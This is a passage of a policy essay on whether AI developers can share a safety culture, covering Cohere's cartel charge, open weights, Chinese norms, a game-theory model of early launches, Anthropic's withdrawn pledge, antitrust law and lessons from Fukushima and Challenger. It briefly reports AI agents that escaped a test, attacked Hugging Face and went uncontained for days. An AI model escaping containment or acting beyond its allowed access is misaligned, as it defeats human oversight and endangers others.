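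People who concentrate on catastrophic risk can reply that many present harms already have laws and regulators. A worker can sue over discrimination and win compensation, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* reports that Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, argued in July that caution is sensible because experts disagree about what is coming and the stakes are very high. His proposal therefore applies special rules only to the most capable models.

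The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened this reply, because an AI system escaping its test is no longer hypothetical, but it did not show that the safety agenda is broad enough. Some measures serve both sides, such as protection for whistleblowers, who may report a biased product as well as a dangerous test. The main conflict is over power. Keeping a model's weights private makes it harder to misuse the model to make a weapon, but it also lets a few companies decide who can use the best models. People who most fear weapons and people who most fear monopoly could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to release the weights.

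### Cohere's charge of a cartel

The day after Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development, Gomez sharply criticised the idea of a standards body run by the leading companies. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs rules but called the largest American developers' plan "a cartel by any other name". He objected to a few companies writing the rules, setting the pace of development for everyone and asking for relief from competition law to do it.

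Gomez drew on two precedents. In 1975 the American securities regulator gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing criteria for rivals to earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such firms. They were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In the 1980s European carmakers argued that they should control who could sell and repair their cars because cars were complex and safety-critical, and they obtained an exemption from competition law.

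The rating example is his better one, because the proposed standards body would accredit auditors whom developers would probably pay. The history is a little more complicated than he suggests. The regulator approved several more firms in the 1980s and 1990s, and mergers brought the number back to three. The faulty ratings also had causes besides a lack of competitors, including poor models of the housing market. But the example shows how an official label can make people trust a judgement paid for by whoever is being judged.

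Some officials share Gomez's suspicion. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could agree on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He said this could look like "moat digging", or keeping competitors out.

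Hassabis's July proposal partly answers Gomez. He wanted a board with a majority of independent technical experts, alongside people from industry, government and open-source development. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Several of these features would make it harder for the leading companies to use the body against small rivals.

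The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later planned without government oversight, may not keep them. 李 reports that the White House's own plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's, publicly opposed it. Their opposition to new rules therefore helped bring about the arrangement that Gomez finds most objectionable. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Gomez wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry.

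Hassabis also told Axios that passing through the new body would carry prestige, because it would mark a company as one that matters. He meant this as a reason to take part. In the terms of the ingroup projection model, the body would decide who counts as a typical serious developer, and companies outside it would seem less serious.

### Zuckerberg, Huang and open models

Zuckerberg objects that developers don't need one another's permission to be careful. In September he wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models at a safe pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm, and said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking others to do the same. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse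 AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he does want a wide and varied network of independent evaluators, and thinks a balance of power among companies is itself a safeguard.

Some events support Zuckerberg's view. Anthropic delayed its next model on its own in November, and two American states are pursuing OpenAI over its agents' actions. But liability applies only after harm has occurred, and only up to what a company can pay. All the developers that admitted breaches in 2026, including Meta, already had the incentives he describes. Neither Hassabis nor SAFA's other backers appear to have answered him directly. Meta has meanwhile signed the White House accord, which includes some joint work on standards, so it opposes coordination on pace more firmly than coordination in general.

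Huang said in September that predictions that AI could destroy humanity are "not grounded on science" and that making them is irresponsible, The Straits Times reports. He thinks safety is a matter for engineers rather than lawmakers, because people build AI systems and can therefore control them, and he expects the market to punish companies that release unsafe products. Hassabis's remark about uncertainty comes closest to a reply, because it gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the worst forecasts being right. OpenAI's agents are a counterexample to Huang's argument about control, because people built them and then failed to contain them for days. Huang's company sells chips to nearly all these developers and would lose from a slowdown, which gives him a reason to prefer this view, though it doesn't make him wrong.

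Developers that publish their models' weights have a more practical objection, because a rule requiring strict control of weights would stop them from doing business as they do now. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Huang circulated a letter in July supporting open-weight models, and that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that another group, an alliance with more than 120 members, had proposed its own safety guidelines by August.

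Hassabis replies that the same tests should apply to every frontier model, open or closed. That is fair for testing, and a review before release matters even more for an open model because its maker can't withdraw it afterwards. Equal treatment is harder for safeguards that only a closed model can have. Rules requiring such safeguards would in effect make closed models the standard for everyone, and SAFA might apply those rules to open models whose makers had no part in writing them. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would fall outside the first evaluations but could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough.

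### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have their own safety norms, which partly overlap with the American ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but that December they were among 17 companies that signed safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with the government. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on the risks of advanced AI.

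Most of that would be familiar at OpenAI or Google. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to define in advance the risks that would stop them from releasing a model, while the Chinese commitments set no such thresholds. Other Chinese organisations have since filled some of the gap. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with thresholds for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Under it, developers should take extra care when a model reaches a "yellow line" and must not let one cross a "red line". The government's own safety guidance, revised that September, also covers loss of control and misuse to make weapons.

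None of this shows that Chinese developers apply such thresholds. Z.ai signed safety commitments in both Seoul and China but still had no published framework in the summer of 2026. Mistral, a French company, also broke its Seoul commitment, so a broken commitment is hardly evidence of a distinctly Chinese attitude to safety.

The deeper differences concern what safety covers and who is responsible for it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Chinese national rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a company may work to prevent political offence, which an American developer would not regard as safety work. Chinese developers also largely leave the gravest risks to the state, and some see openness as a protection. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, argues that broad access to a technology makes it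 more secure than barriers do. His view is closer to those of Mistral and the open-weight alliance than to Anthropic's.

Hassabis wants his standards to cover every frontier model, whatever country it comes from. The clearest gap in his plan, according to TechCentral, is that he doesn't explain how a body based in the United States would make Chinese companies submit models for testing. The American government could keep untested models out of its own market, but it couldn't stop Chinese companies from selling them elsewhere. A standard that treats government responsibility as mere passivity would also give Chinese developers a reason to see it as American rather than common.

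### Ways to limit dominance

Open membership would address Gomez's complaint most directly, but it can attract careless companies, as Responsible Care did, while selective entry like the Frontier Model Forum's leaves them out. It would be better to publish the conditions for joining and admit any company in the world that meets them, which the American securities regulator failed to do for rating firms in 1975. Each developer that has to follow the rules should also have a vote. Otherwise Meta could be subject to SAFA's standards without having had a say in them.

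Rotating the leadership gives each member a turn at setting the agenda. The G20 works this way, and Britain hopes to use its turn in 2027 to promote international AI standards. But a chair who serves for a year depends on permanent staff, who usually know more and write the drafts, and the smallest companies can spare the fewest people for the job. Rotation among SAFA's three founders would change even less, because they already agree on most of what a safety framework should contain.

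Giving outsiders a role in writing standards could bring in values that no developer holds. Brookings proposes that civil society and industry both help write standards for companies' behaviour, and that governments oversee the process and then enforce the result. It cites international rules against money laundering, which began as standards and became hard for any country to ignore. The Dumfries House Principles are a smaller experiment of this kind. The Ditchley Foundation drafted them in about two months of negotiation with the companies, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, and they start from human dignity rather than from the dangerous capabilities of models.

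Outsiders have to be independent in their values as well as their pay. Before Hassabis published his plan, he discussed it with virtually every major AI laboratory, as the *Los Angeles Times* article "DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog" (2026) reports, and he also briefed American and European officials. People who would suffer other harms from AI had less chance to shape the plan. Among the reported candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser, Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Beth Barnes once worked at OpenAI. Their expertise is the reason to want them. But a nominally independent board drawn mainly from such experts would share the founders' assumptions about which risks count, and none of the people so far named for the senior posts comes from a trade union or a foreign government.

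A short list of minimum rules with room for differences beyond them, like the arrangement at Luton Airport, fits the psychological evidence best. For AI developers, the rules might be to report serious incidents to one another, prove that a test environment is sealed before starting a hacking test, and let outsiders examine the most capable models before release. Cohere could then give most of its attention to customers' code, Mistral could publish weights that had passed the examination, and Chinese companies could report through their government. Libnanews reports that at the Paris meeting in November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could oversee models differently while working together to assess risks.

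Minimum rules can end up requiring only what everyone already does, as happened in the American oil industry. Developers would also have to agree on what belongs in the minimum, and the hardest case is whether to publish model weights. If an examination found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would want a rule against publishing its weights, and a company built on open models would lose a product. A rule that every company found comfortable would leave that model available to anyone. The navy's habits dominated American nuclear power and probably made the plants safer. A norm that comes from the most powerful members should therefore be examined, and the others should be able to argue against it, but its origin is not a reason to drop it.

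## When does a common safety identity fail or do harm?

Developers might break common rules that they all helped to write, because a company that waits for its safety tests to finish may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even a successful shared identity can do harm, because a close community may stop listening to outsiders and to its own doubters.

### Two developers and an early launch

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each have a new model that needs three more months of testing. If both wait, customers trust the models and each company earns 3 units. If only one ships early, it takes the market and earns 4, and the other earns nothing. If both ship early, the faults put customers off and each earns 1. In the table, A's earnings come first.

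| | B waits | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A ships early | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns 1 more by shipping early, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B ships. B is in the same position, so both ship and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A common identity could solve the problem if it made each company care about the other's earnings. Suppose A adds its rival's earnings to its own, after multiplying them by a weight w. If B waits, A values waiting at 3 + 3w and shipping at 4. If B ships, A values waiting at 4w and shipping at 1 + w. Waiting is therefore at least as good as shipping when

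3 + 3w ≥ 4 and 4w ≥ 1 + w

Both conditions reduce to w ≥ 1/3, which means that A cares at least a third as much about B as about itself. At exactly a third, A is indifferent, and above that it does best to wait whatever B does. But a company's investors would expect the weight to be zero, and the experiments on students can't show that a common identity would move executives this far.

A penalty of 1 for shipping early has the same effect even if the developers feel no concern for each other. It cuts A's payoff from shipping early from 4 to 3, or from 1 to 0, which equals what A would get by waiting. Any larger penalty makes waiting the better choice. The penalty could come from a regulator, an insurer or angry customers.

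A common safety identity that only one company holds leaves that company worse off than if neither held it. Suppose A gives B's earnings a weight of 1/2, and B gives A's no weight. If B ships, A values waiting at 2 (half of B's earnings of 4) and shipping at 1.5, so A waits and earns nothing. A would do the same next time, and B knows it. If this continues, A drops out and the public is left with the careless company's models.

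*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, analyses this kind of problem. OpenAI's summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), lists five factors that make rivals more likely to cooperate, four of which correspond to numbers in the table. A bigger shared gain from safe development raises the 3, a smaller advantage from cutting corners lowers the 4, and a shared downside, such as public distrust of the whole industry, lowers the 1. Lower exposure to a rival's cheating raises the 0. The summary's example is a European rule requiring lead-free solder in electronics sold in the EU, so that no company lost sales there to one that refused to use it.

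The fifth factor, trust, makes no difference in the table as it stands, because A earns most by shipping even when it is certain that B will wait. If the advantage from shipping alone fell from 4 to 2, A's best choice would depend on trust, and it would do best to wait if it thought B at least as likely to wait as to ship. Joint reviews and shared tests, which build trust, may therefore achieve little until something else makes shipping alone less profitable.

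### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's new policy, in which Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic was describing A's position in the one-sided case.

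Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, but its tests could not show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could put the strongest safeguards in place alone.

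GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The pledge was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI's analysts criticise Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was stronger, but they came to see the new policy as more honest than a promise the company would not have kept.

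The larger change is that, for the most demanding safeguards, Anthropic now starts at a lower level and will raise it if other developers do or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Two developers following the new rule, neither clearly ahead, could wait for each other indefinitely. But Anthropic also promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable, so one company moving first might be enough to end the wait.

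Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could destroy humanity, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that people should judge each change on its merits instead of presuming that change is bad. That is reasonable for a company's internal rules, but a promise meant to influence rivals gives them a reason to wait only if they expect it to hold when it becomes hard to keep.

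Later events suggest that waiting may cost less than Anthropic feared, at least for short periods. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when it announced in November that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough were also circulating. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, which may indicate how long it thinks it can wait if its rivals do not.

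Competition can also encourage companies to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This gives companies more reason to be careful, even if they dislike their rivals. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race on safety, which does more harm than good if even the best safety practice is inadequate.

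### What rivals may lawfully agree

The companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to wait, but the same table of earnings could also describe two firms that keep a better product off the market so they can go on charging for the old one. Competition law exists to prevent that. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban.

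Rivals have considerable room to cooperate on safety. In 2014 the American authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Mondaq's analysis for companies, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, likens exchanging incident reports, model weaknesses and defence methods to that kind of sharing. Discussions of release dates, training budgets and the speed of development come closer to what the law forbids, because companies compete on those things. Any developer may slow down on its own, but the legal risk begins when developers promise one another to do so. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that such a promise could count as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing statutory protection for joint research covers it only in part.

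Sincere safety norms have broken competition law before. The code of ethics of America's National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to compete for work on price, because low bids would supposedly lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck the rule down, holding that competitors can't defend limits on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In Europe, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros in 2021 because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, cites the case as a warning to AI companies. The carmakers had turned a minimum standard into a maximum, and AI developers could unintentionally do the same if they agreed how much testing was enough.

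American officials have offered meetings and perhaps guidance, but no antitrust exemption. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was suspicious of the idea from the start, though he was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any laboratory with a concrete concern would get a meeting, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of competition specialists, almost all of whom opposed a congressional exemption. Many wanted guidance from the authorities.

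Guidance would not stop private parties from suing companies, because it commits only the agencies that issue it. In September a lawsuit claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow down, potentially harming their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

*EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the EU's top competition official argued that month that competition among AI companies reduces risk. Asked about Amodei's call to slow down, a Commission spokesman said it was up to companies to prove that their services are safe. He added that the Commission would not hold bilateral talks on the proposal, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis. According to a summary of *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, by the competition lawyer Stijn Huijts,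 carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they don't make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

The law therefore permits most of what a shared safety culture needs, including joint incident reviews and standards open to any company. It mainly obstructs private agreements on pace. A government could remove that obstacle by ordering companies to wait, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. The order would also supply the penalty that makes waiting worthwhile.

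### What the nuclear village could not see

A safety community can be too close even if it is lawful. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO).

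Japanese critics called this circle the "nuclear village". Retired officials took jobs in the industry they had supervised, and regulators relied on the utilities' expertise. In the early 1990s, the regulators decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power, and asked the utilities to draft the reasons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American regulator required its plants to prepare for severe damage, including by keeping extra emergency equipment. Japan's regulator knew of these measures but did not pass them on. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed them on and TEPCO had adopted them.

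People in the village also shared the belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the defences were designed for less than 6. Managers responded by asking for more study. The company's public identity as a safe operator discouraged it from making the plant safer. TEPCO admitted after the disaster that it had hesitated to add protection partly because local people might conclude that the plant was unsafe.

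Peer review did not correct this. Nuclear operators had founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl, to extend worldwide the kind of mutual inspection that INPO carries out in America. TEPCO was a member, but WANO's reviewers looked mainly at a plant's day-to-day operation. They did not normally assess whether its design could withstand an extreme flood, or whether the crew could cope once the core began to melt. After 2011 WANO added emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some questions of design to its reviews, and made them more frequent.

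Reviewers from abroad therefore gave no protection, because all the members had accepted a scope that excluded the question that mattered. AI rules have a similar gap. Huijts argues that the EU's AI Act generally leaves out internal research models and testing before release, which is where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

The Onagawa nuclear plant is a counterexample to the charge of insularity. It was even closer to the earthquake's centre than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulators and the same "nuclear village", but a different owner, Tohoku Electric. When the company planned the plant around 1970, Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, insisted on building it nearly 15 metres above the sea, although colleagues thought 12 was enough. The wave reached about 13 metres, and the reactors shut down safely. Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati, who compared the two companies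 in 2014, credited Tohoku Electric's stronger safety culture. Kurokawa had blamed the disaster partly on Japanese habits of obedience and "groupism", and several critics objected that this excused the people who made the decisions. Onagawa supports the critics, because one stubborn engineer with enough standing got the plant built high enough.

### Loyalty and dissent

Close groups may discourage people like Hirai. The psychologist Irving Janis called this danger groupthink in 1972, after studying decisions such as President Kennedy's approval of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In Janis's account, members of a close group want to agree, so they suppress their doubts and take one another's silence for consent. They also come to think the group is too capable or too moral to go badly wrong, which is a risk for developers who see themselves as the responsible ones.

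The *Challenger* disaster shows that a shared norm can do harm even when everyone follows it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers at NASA and its contractor had seen hot gas damage the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Each time, they followed the accepted procedure and judged the damage tolerable, and they came to see it as normal. The evening before the launch, the contractor's engineers argued that the cold would make the seals less reliable. Their managers overruled them, partly because the engineers lacked the kind of numbers that the shared culture accepted as proof. An AI tester with a concern that none of the agreed tests cover would be in the same position.

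Experiments have given mixed support to the theory of groupthink. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined earlier studies in 1994 and found that groups held together by members' liking for one another tended to make worse decisions, while groups held together by commitment to the task tended to make better ones. This favours shared work on particular hazards over events designed to build friendships between rival developers' staff.

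Dominic Packer, a social psychologist, questioned the idea that loyalty leads to silence. In a 2009 paper on avoiding groupthink, he found that students who identified strongly with their university were willing to dissent about problems that affected the whole group, while weakly identified students kept quiet. His 2010 paper with Alison Chasteen found that strongly identified members were more willing to challenge a norm when they thought about its harm to the group rather than to individuals. People who care little about a group have less reason to put up with the discomfort of correcting it.

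Packer's students risked little by speaking up, but an employee who does so can lose a job. His finding also concerns harm to the group, whereas unsafe AI may mostly harm outsiders. An engineer who identifies with the community of AI developers may object to a norm that would disgrace it but accept one that benefits every member at the public's expense, as the engineers' ban on price competition did. Loyal dissent can protect outsiders only if members believe that the group exists to protect the public, which Canadian engineers promise to do when they receive their rings.

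### Talking about safety instead of changing it

Susan Silbey argued in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), a review of research on safety and culture, that companies and researchers usually reduce safety culture to the attitudes of individuals, often those with the least authority. This makes accidents look like carelessness on the shop floor and draws attention away from who sets the schedule, who controls the budget and whose interests conflict. Philadelphia Electric's response to Peach Bottom was an example.

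Silbey's critique applies to a common safety identity because it is easier to say "we are all safety people" than to say that the safety team may stop a launch. A tester and a chief executive can both call themselves safety people even when only the chief executive has any power over the launch date. The slogan may even make it awkward for the tester to point this out.

A related habit is safetywashing, which means presenting something else as progress on safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared dozens of models' general capability scores, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with their results on tests that researchers describe as measuring safety. Many of the safety results rose closely in line with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and announce its better safety scores as progress without having done any separate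 work on safety. Other tests did not follow capability in this way, so the paper proposes choosing measures that a more capable model won't automatically pass. A common test suite without such measures would let every developer look safer each year simply by building more powerful models.

Companies can also do less than they promise. Mowshowitz thinks the promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is excellent, but says evaluators are not getting all of it, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. He believes the companies are still doing something useful by letting evaluators in.

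People can, however, hold a company to its public claims. Anthropic says its old policy forced it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, because it could not otherwise have met its own standard. In November, shortly before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. The charge had force because Anthropic claims to be careful. Inside a company, an evaluator who is refused a document can likewise point to the company's promise and ask who decided to refuse it.
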